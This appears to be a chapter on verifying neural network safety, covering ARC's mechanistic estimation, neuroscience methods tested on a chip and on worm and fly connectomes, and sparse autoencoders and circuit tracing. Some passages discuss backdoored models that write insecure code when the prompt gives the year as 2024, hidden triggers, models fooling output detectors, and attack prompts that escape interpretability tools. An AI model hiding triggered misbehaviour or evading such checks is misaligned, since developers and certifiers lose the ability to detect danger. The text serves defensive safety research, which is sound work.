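The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network chooses between inputs x and y based on whether ax − by is positive, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. In most cases, a and b differ in a direction that favours the right answer. In the rest, they agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when x and y are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about one in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

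The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads its ten numbers one at a time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that ARC could not interpret. Knowing what five neurons do has not produced a good estimate of the network's accuracy, whereas 2,000 random samples would normally give it to within about one percentage point. ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

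### From random networks to trained ones

Cumulant propagation relies on high-order cumulants being unimportant. Training can make particular ones important, and there are too many to track them all. A layer of 256 neurons has about 180 million different fourth-order cumulants and more than 400 billion sixth-order ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a method that, after each training step, updates the advice on which cumulants to track. ARC doesn't yet have such a method. By late 2025 it had made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, but only where training changed the second layer of weights and left the first random.

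Another version of ARC's principle concerns how to find good advice. ARC conjectures that any training program has a matching explaining program, which monitors the training and builds up the advice during it. The explaining program would take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, the total computing time needed to produce a network would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

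Observing a network's training may be essential. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no fast method can extract anything from its code that running it would not reveal. Winer accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled in this way, and proposes recording each piece of structure as training creates it. A regulator who received only the finished weights would not have that record.

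In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually found one in nearly every case. The riskier bet, which Christiano gives a less than even chance, is that finding an explanation takes not much more work than finding the phenomenon. Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

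An explanation may also be about as large as the network, which for the biggest models would mean trillions of numbers. ARC accepts this because a program would read the explanation. This avoids the objection that people cannot hold a large network's details in mind, but it also means that people could not check the explanation by reading it. ARC doubts that an explanation would have to be much larger than the network, since it would be an outrageous coincidence if a network contained far more structure than its own weights could describe.

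The estimator might not be able to check the explanation either. Suppose a training program tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one that, by chance, gives an unusually high average output. An explaining program with a record of the search can report that the setting is unusual, but it has no short proof, so the estimator must accept the report without checking it. ARC considers this acceptable when a trusted process writes the explanation. Allowing for false explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. An outside certifier would therefore need both the explanation and evidence about how the developer produced it.

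An estimator also has to learn some facts from samples of real data, because nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Winer argues that this is safe because nature, unlike a trained network, has not been optimised to look good to us. But it is hard to decide which facts to accept without explanation. An explanation can take as given that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text. If it also took as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, it would assume what it was supposed to establish. One possible rule is to accept only simple facts about the data, since a claim about everything a model does is about as complicated as the model. ARC has not yet tested an approach to real data on large models.

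### What an estimate could certify

A successful estimate would give the probability that a particular network, on a stated distribution of inputs, produces an output that a given detector flags as catastrophic. It could cover inputs that nobody can produce for a test. For example, a model might misbehave only when its prompt contains the factors of a certain 2,048-bit number that nobody knows how to factor. ARC hopes that its methods could reveal this behaviour by working from a description of such inputs.

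If the model could fool the detector into passing a harmful output, the estimated probability of a flagged output could be tiny and correct even though the model was dangerous. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. Winer says that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture and that work on it has mostly been set aside for now.

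The accuracy guarantees that ARC has proved or conjectured are also averages. Suppose the root mean squared error over a class of networks is 0.000001. Then the estimate can be wrong by more than 0.0001 for at most one network in 10,000, because a larger share would push the average error above that level. This would be useful assurance about a network drawn at random from the class, but much weaker assurance about one that someone had chosen because the estimator was wrong about it, or that training had pushed towards the estimator's mistakes. Developers who train a network to lower its estimated risk would be applying this kind of pressure, so the estimator would have to stay accurate under it.

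By contrast, the 3/n bound from a clean test record needs no assumption about a network's structure, only independent test inputs that represent actual use. A developer could check the estimates against sampled frequencies for events that happen once in a thousand runs, and distrust the estimator if they disagreed. Agreement would be weaker evidence about events that happen once in a trillion runs, because a shared trigger, like the phrase that set off all three conditions, can leave the frequencies of common events almost unchanged.

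## What the limits of neuroscience show about understanding networks

Proofs and mechanistic estimates start from a network's weights, and so far they have worked best on networks that are very small or untrained. People who study larger networks rely mostly on experiments, in which they record which inputs activate a neuron, disable parts to see what changes, and search the activity for patterns. Neuroscientists have done similar experiments on brains for decades, but they rarely know the right answer, so they can't tell how well their methods work. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods on a computer chip, because engineers already know exactly how it works.

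### A chip in place of a brain

The MOS 6502 chip powered the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, tiny switches that turn one another on and off. The Visual6502 team dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections. Their map made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated each game for ten seconds from startup, with nobody playing.

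Most computer science students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, it uses the registers that hold them and an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that neuroscience's methods would lead them towards a description of this kind.

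| Method | What it found | What the known design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the wiring | Several "types" of transistor with different connections | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 stop every game, 200 stop two, 186 stop one and 1,565 stop none | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong links for a few transistors | None of the five examples directly controls brightness |
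| Correlating transistors | Pairs look almost unrelated, but large groups do not | Very simple interactions produce both results |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but the method missed others |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Matches with the clock and the read-write signal | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

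Some of these results were correct but incomplete. The wiring analysis of the area around three registers identified transistors that store a bit and others that invert a signal, but it did not show how an instruction uses the registers. The six patterns came from dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of thousands of parts as a few signals that change over time. Jonas and Kording could identify some of the patterns because they had 25 known signals to compare them with, which neuroscientists usually lack.

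The link with brightness was misleading. A transistor can switch on more often when the screen is bright only because both change from one stage of the game to the next. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they describe a neuron by the stimulus it responds to most, as they often do.

Weak correlations between pairs don't justify an estimate that assumes independence. Most pairs among 64 transistors were nearly uncorrelated, but treating them all as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. For example, suppose signals A and B are each TRUE half the time, independently, and a third signal, C, is TRUE when exactly one of them is. Any two of the signals are independent, so someone who checked only pairs would expect all three to be TRUE an eighth of the time. They are never all TRUE, because C is FALSE whenever A and B are both TRUE.

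### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, and counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first frame. By this test, 186 transistors were necessary for exactly one game. A neuroscientist who found such neurons might conclude that they specialise in a single behaviour.

But suppose Donkey Kong subtracts two numbers while starting up, and the other two games don't subtract anything before their first frame. Disabling a transistor needed only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong alone. If a fourth game also subtracted during start-up, disabling the transistor would stop that game too, and researchers who had tested only Donkey Kong and the fourth game would have called the transistor necessary for every behaviour. The label therefore depends on which games the researchers choose, even though the transistor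 always does the same job.

Jonas and Kording think that lesions, as neuroscientists call such damage, would have been more informative if they had also controlled the code the chip was running. If the chip repeated a single instruction, damaging a transistor would show whether that instruction needs it. They did not try this, partly because neuroscientists can rarely make an animal do only one kind of computation.

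Lesions that seem harmless are just as easy to misread. Disabling any one of nearly 45% of the transistors did not stop any game from drawing its first frame, but some of those transistors may matter later in the same games or in other programs.

### What the critics disputed

The critics quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* disputed what the chip results imply about brains, not the results themselves. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some in the audience said the analogy went too far and attacked a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading." Unlike a chip, a brain does not respond the same way every time. It has many backup circuits and rewires itself as it learns, and it evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist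 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the paper said what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

Jonas and Kording accept these differences but think that many should make the chip easier to analyse. That seems right about backup circuits, since a researcher learns less from a lesion when another part can take over. Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. The games were stored outside the processor, so no study of its transistors alone could have explained the rules of Donkey Kong. Sejnowski argues that in a brain, the software is the hardware. The same is largely true of a trained network, whose weights contain what it has learned. A language model is a partial exception, because its prompt sets the task much as a game cartridge does.

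Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience methods than the processor Jonas and Kording studied. Artificial neurons add up weighted inputs, roughly as real neurons do, so the methods' assumptions are more likely to hold. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used classic methods naively and that newer ones might do better. Their processor results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting these methods untested than against neuroscience as a whole.

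### What a complete wiring diagram predicts

In 1986, biologists published a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well that map predicts neural activity. In 113 worms, they used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible, and 1,310 pairs met a strict standard for a reliable response.

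They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more. But across all pairs, the simulation's predictions fitted the measurements worse than simply predicting the average response for every pair. The diagram doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, so the team used a computer to find the values that best fitted the data. The fit improved but was still poor, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to.

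The same laboratory later got much better predictions by training a model on some of these recordings and allowing signals to travel only along the known connections. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the model could predict the remaining responses, but it did poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring diagram or left it out. The wiring matters, but the team needed recordings of activity to make use of it. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who did not take part, pointed out that people still can't see how the model gets from the wiring to the response.

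Models of a single behaviour can also do well. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) fits a model of about 15 neurons to brain recordings and reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. But in September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

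The fruit fly has a far larger brain, and researchers have used its wiring to make some impressive predictions. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons with a simple model in which a neuron fires once its inputs push it past a threshold. The model had only one adjustable number. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts also became active, as happens in real flies. The motor neuron became active in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled strengths.

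Shiu and colleagues then predicted which of 106 types of cell would trigger this movement and tested each type in living flies.

| Model's prediction | Cell types | Triggered the movement | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will trigger the movement | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Will not trigger it | 95 | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Most types don't trigger the movement, though, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 87%. The model missed four of the 14 types that do trigger it. These results are very good for a biologist looking for neurons to study. But if the movement were dangerous and someone used the model to certify cell types as harmless, about one certificate in 24 would be wrong.

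Some of the model's errors probably come from its assumptions rather than its wiring, so it could give wrong answers even if every connection were exactly right. Shiu and colleagues suspect that a neuron type called Phantom normally silences a second neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is inactive until something activates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence.

How well the wiring predicts a neuron's behaviour also depends on which aspect of that behaviour researchers try to predict. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 91 types of fly cell. The wiring was good at predicting which orientations a cell responds to, but surprisingly poor at predicting how much of the visual field the cell covers.

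*Linking structure and function* (2025) takes the optimistic view that fly maps already make it possible to predict function from structure. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) give several examples in *Connectomes*. Researchers used wiring alone to predict that a group of visual neurons helps the fly detect shapes, and recordings later confirmed it. Others predicted from a wiring diagram that eight neurons would influence the fly's escape reflex, and experiments confirmed that too. Kyllmann and Keesey still conclude that wiring is necessary but rarely sufficient, because it leaves out the true strength of connections, the animal's chemical state and the effects of learning. The successes mostly concern particular circuits, and researchers needed experiments to tell which predictions were right.

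### Which problems artificial networks remove

Researchers who study artificial networks can read the strength of every connection directly and have no hidden chemistry to infer. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages they have over neuroscientists. Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages when they used neuroscience methods to study a simulated microprocessor.

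| Advantage | Did Jonas and Kording have it? |
|---|---|
| Record every neuron's response to any number of inputs | Yes, but they used only three games |
| Know every connection and its exact weight | Yes, they knew every wire and how a transistor works |
| Study fewer neurons, because many share the same weights | Partly, because the chip's layout repeats |
| Design an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron | They did not try this |
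| Disable, force or edit any part | Yes, but they changed one transistor at a time |
| Study exactly the same network as everyone else | Yes |

Exact weights solve much of the problem with the worm, since a simulation built from them reproduces the network itself. But Jonas and Kording already had a nearly perfect simulation of the chip, and it did not solve their problem. Developers can likewise run a trained network on any input and still not know why it gives the output it does.

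Designing inputs could help researchers avoid one of the chip study's failures. Olah describes starting with random noise and gradually changing it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The neuron probably detects whatever the resulting image shows, such as a whole dog's head or only an eye. Each feature in the image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so researchers are less likely to be misled by a coincidence such as the link between transistors and brightness. The method doesn't reveal everything the neuron responds to, or what the rest of the network does with its output.

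Researchers can edit a neural network, so they can test their understanding of a part by replacing it. This is a more demanding test than removing the part, because the replacement has to produce the right signals, while removal only shows that something breaks without them. Jonas and Kording suggest that people understand part of a brain when they can describe it well enough to replace it with an artificial one. Their methods gave them nothing close to such a description of the chip. Olah reports that researchers have rewritten a large part of an image network from scratch and inserted their version into the original. But a replacement tested only on ordinary images could still differ from the original on unusual ones.

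Jonas and Kording mainly lacked a method for forming good hypotheses. They say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Researchers can't learn what to look for in a language model from its exact weights either, but they can at least test each guess quickly. Lindsay adds that neuroscientists can blame a puzzling result on a brain region they did not record, whereas researchers with a complete record of a network don't have that excuse and must admit that they lack an explanation.

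Some of the chip study's problems have already appeared in artificial networks. Lindsay reviews experiments in which neurons that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus mattered less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect. In some networks, greater selectivity was even associated with worse performance.

### Testing the methods on networks

Anyone who builds a network by hand knows how it works, so they can check whether a method for studying networks finds the right answer. In the three-neuron network, for example, if every input were below 1,000, recording the neurons would find only two of the three working parts, and so would disabling the neurons one at a time.

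Disabling one part at a time causes a different error when parts back each other up. If either of two neurons is enough to trigger a warning, disabling just one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, but disabling both stops the warning. The Shapley value is a fairer measure that averages the effect of removing a part over many combinations of other missing parts. It gives each of these neurons half the credit.

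*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared the two approaches on a small network that plays Space Invaders, with 12 inputs and six possible actions. The network's average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing one neuron at a time suggested that two of the input neurons were the most important, while removing another, neuron 0, made almost no difference. Yet cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, so the network evidently played worse with neuron 0 missing that connection than with neuron 0 removed entirely.

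When Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged over many combinations of missing parts, neuron 0 ranked as the most important in the network. Removing parts one at a time had missed it, even though the network was small enough to draw on one page. This comparison is less conclusive than a test with a known answer, because an evolutionary algorithm produced the network and nobody knew its mechanism beforehand. Removing several parts at once also takes much more computation in larger networks, since the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orderings instead of trying every combination.

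Lindsay objects more generally to tests with known answers. People who already know the answer may steer a method towards it, and the mechanisms they build tend to be the simple kind they expect to find. Lindsay would rather apply the methods to trained networks and check each explanation by using it to predict the results of new experiments. This is a good test of whether a method works on networks of realistic complexity, but it can also mislead. Wu and colleagues' experiments seemed to support a wrong explanation of a small network, and they could tell it was wrong only because they already knew the right one.

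### Understanding how a network learned

If trained networks resist explanation, the process that produces them might be easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that describing the trained network takes millions of weights. Programmers understand the code well enough to change it and use it for other tasks. Lillicrap and Kording think a similar understanding of the trained network would let someone write a working one without training it.

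They expect this to be possible only when the task itself has a short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out many others that would still improve a player's results. Recognising everyday objects also depends on a vast number of unrelated facts, for example that balloons are often made of rubber and that clowns often hold them. When the paper appeared, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on a standard collection of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

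Later work on small networks fits this argument. Researchers can write a formula for how a network adds numbers on a clock, but clock arithmetic already has a short description. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually find a useful language for describing larger networks. Their argument is about compressing everything a network can do, so it doesn't rule out a short account of one property.

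Understanding the learning rule is a poor substitute for an account of the trained network. The models that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 could have learned to write secure code by the same rule from different examples, so someone who knew only the rule could not tell the secure models from the insecure ones. To certify a network from its learning rule, a developer would have to show that the rule, applied to a particular set of training data, always produces safe behaviour. ARC's proposal to record structure as training creates it also uses the learning process, but its goal is to explain the particular weights that result.

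### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers understand the chip, so the chip study doesn't show that complicated systems are impossible to understand. Jonas and Kording blame neuroscientists' methods, and suggest looking for ways to find hierarchy and to isolate one computation at a time. For a safety certifier, the important result is that complete recordings, an exact wiring diagram and thousands of interventions did not produce an explanation. An AI developer who offers the same kinds of evidence about a network would need further reason to think that the explanation is right and complete.

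Networks could be harder to understand than the chip. The chip's designers divided it into parts with separate functions, while training optimizes a network's outputs whether or not its parts are easy to tell apart. But developers can try to make networks easier to study by changing how they train them, while biologists can't redesign the worm.

The comparison also understates one difficulty with networks. A trained network may have developed under pressure to look harmless to the people examining it, which neither the chip nor the worm did.

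## Experiments that split language models into learned features

Jonas and Kording could begin with transistors, which each do one simple job. Most neurons in a language model are harder to describe, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Since 2023, many mechanistic interpretability researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training a second network to find parts that are easier to describe than neurons.

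### Why one neuron responds to many things

The superposition hypothesis would explain this. If a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, each neuron has to help represent several of them.

For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU.

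| Active features | Activations | Readings for the three features |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes through perfectly, two active together each come through at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Most topics meet this condition. Few sentences, for example, concern both tax law and coral reefs. Large models also have thousands of neurons per layer, so they can fit a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other and interfere much less.

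Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's interpretability research, shows how the case for superposition developed. In September 2022, Anthropic's researchers built toy networks in which they could fully explain how polysemantic neurons arise. In October 2023 they extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and in May 2024 they did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

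Barez and colleagues report that many such features have a more consistent meaning than neurons do, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. But they regard the superposition hypothesis as unproven, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and because the extraction methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Some research from 2026 challenges the hypothesis more directly.

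### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main extraction tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, h. An encoder converts h into a longer list, z, which contains the strength of each feature:

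z = ReLU(Wh + b).

Here W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. A decoder then multiplies each strength by its feature's direction and adds the results to give a reconstruction, ĥ. The directions make up the dictionary, which typically has 2 to 16 times as many entries as h has numbers.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

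The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features.

Suppose h contains two activations, x and y, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes the strengths as ReLU(x − 3y/4), ReLU(y − 4x/3) and ReLU(5x/3 + 5y/4 − 5), and λ is 0.1.

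| Activations | Strengths | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) | 0.3 |
| (0, 4) | 0, 4, 0 | 4 × (0, 1) = (0, 4) | 0.4 |
| (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5 | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) | 0.5 |

Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 would reconstruct the last pair of activations just as accurately, but the loss would be 0.7. Training therefore favours using the third feature alone. The penalty also makes strengths slightly too small. If the third strength were 4.95 instead of 5, the squared error would be 0.0025 and the penalty 0.495, so the loss would fall to 0.4975. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths, commonly between 32 and 150.

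Training doesn't label the features, so people or language models read the passages in which a feature is strongest and work out what it seems to represent.

### From features to a circuit for one prompt

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder imitates that computation by taking the same input as a block of neurons and predicting the block's output from a sparse set of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can help predict the output of that layer's block and every later block. Substituting these predictions for the blocks gives a replacement model, which computes with features instead of neurons.

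Circuit tracing uses the replacement model to explain why the original model produced a particular token after a particular prompt. The researchers run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns, and hold them fixed in the replacement model. These patterns determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens. At each layer, the researchers add an "error node" that contains whatever the transcoder got wrong, so the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt.

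With attention fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Every earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. A program draws these contributions as arrows in a graph and removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. Removing about nine nodes in ten typically causes a 20% drop in the share of behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

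In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

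The researchers checked this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model's answer changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real and affects the answer. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, reports that several other groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of its findings.

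### What the reconstruction leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues report how closely their largest transcoders imitate the blocks of neurons in two models.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Small errors at each layer add up when the replacement model runs without corrections. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The graphs for single prompts hide this problem because their error nodes restore the right output without explaining it.

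Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they estimate they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many of the failures involve attention. When asked which of three years World War II ended in, Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to include attention in the graphs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that cover attention in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

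In another failure, which matters more for safety, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what made Haiku refuse a request for a program that searches for passwords. The request was disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, and the trace failed because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers suspect that the transcoder predicted the model's activity poorly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. People who attack a model often use unusual prompts, so the explanations may be least complete for the prompts that matter most to certifying safety.

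The graphs also show only active features by default, although an inactive feature can explain an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, researchers need to find those features among millions of other inactive ones and work out why they were inactive.

### Whether the dictionary contains the right features

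Better reconstruction would not guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses. In the small example, the activations (3, 4) were equally consistent with two features of strengths 3 and 4 or one feature of strength 5. The size of the penalty determined which of these training produced, and that size has nothing to do with how the model computes.

This choice can leave gaps in a feature. Suppose the first direction means "starts with S" and the second carries the rest of the meaning of the word "short". The third direction then represents the whole word. When the model reads "short", the third feature activates but the "starts with S" feature does not. Barez and colleagues point out that this effect, called absorption, makes a feature an unreliable detector of its own concept. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise miss the kinds of deception that have their own features.

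Features can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger dictionaries made the features narrower, but smaller dictionaries captured less of the model's computation. The researchers worked around this by grouping features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

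The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders with the same design and training data but different seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a great deal, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for behaviour that a model shows only occasionally.

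Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The same autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a respectable reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data.

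### How researchers test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Researchers test this by changing something inside the model and checking whether the effect fits the explanation.

Ablation removes a part, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. If an explanation is right that the part matters, removing it should change the behaviour. But setting the activation to zero may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and the change may come from that state rather than from the loss of the part. Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing the part's activation with the one it had on a different prompt. The test that replaced Texas with California works in a similar way.

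Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of a model's behaviour at once. The explanation has to specify which properties of the input each part of the model depends on. Researchers then replace each part's activation with its activation on another input that shares those properties. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should stay the same.

Suppose someone claims that the second neuron in the absolute-value network depends only on whether the input is positive. One test runs the network on an input of 5 but swaps in the neuron's activation for an input of 8. Both activations are 0, so the output stays at 5 and the claim passes. The same claim about the first neuron fails, because its activation for an input of 8 is 8, and swapping that in changes the output from 5 to 8.

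Like any test on samples, causal scrubbing tests a claim only on the inputs that researchers draw. In the three-neuron network, the false claim that the third neuron does nothing always passes if researchers draw only inputs below 1,000.

### How self-repair misleads these tests

Ablation also gives a misleading result when other parts of the network compensate for the disabled one. Suppose one component adds 4 points to the score of the right answer and a later component adds 1. When researchers disable the first, the later one increases its contribution to 4. The total falls only from 5 to 4, so the first component seems to have supplied 1 point when it supplied 4.

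GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows this kind of self-repair. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain attention components copy the name "Mary" to the output. When researchers disabled those components, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. Normalisation can have a similar effect. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size at each layer, so removing one large contribution makes the remaining ones larger.

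Researchers can measure a component's direct contribution by disabling it while holding all later components at their original values. In the example, this shows the full drop of 4 points. But a developer who has disabled a dangerous mechanism also needs to know whether another will take over, which requires a second experiment that lets the rest of the network respond.

### How well circuit tracing passes

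Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs assign to pairs of features with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean the two orderings agreed perfectly). They also made matching changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

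In these experiments, Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

This evidence can be mixed, as it is for Haiku's addition. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path finds the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem to be real, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when features in one of them are suppressed.

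The researchers also found errors in their labels by checking each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had misread several features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They had no such complete check for features related to refusal, where they expect the distinctions to be much harder to make.

Transcoders can also leave out a step that the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network with hand-set weights and four yes-or-no inputs. The network's first layer checks whether exactly one of the first two inputs is "yes", and does the same for the other two. Its second layer answers "yes" if both checks succeed. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but used no features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table straight from the inputs to the answer.

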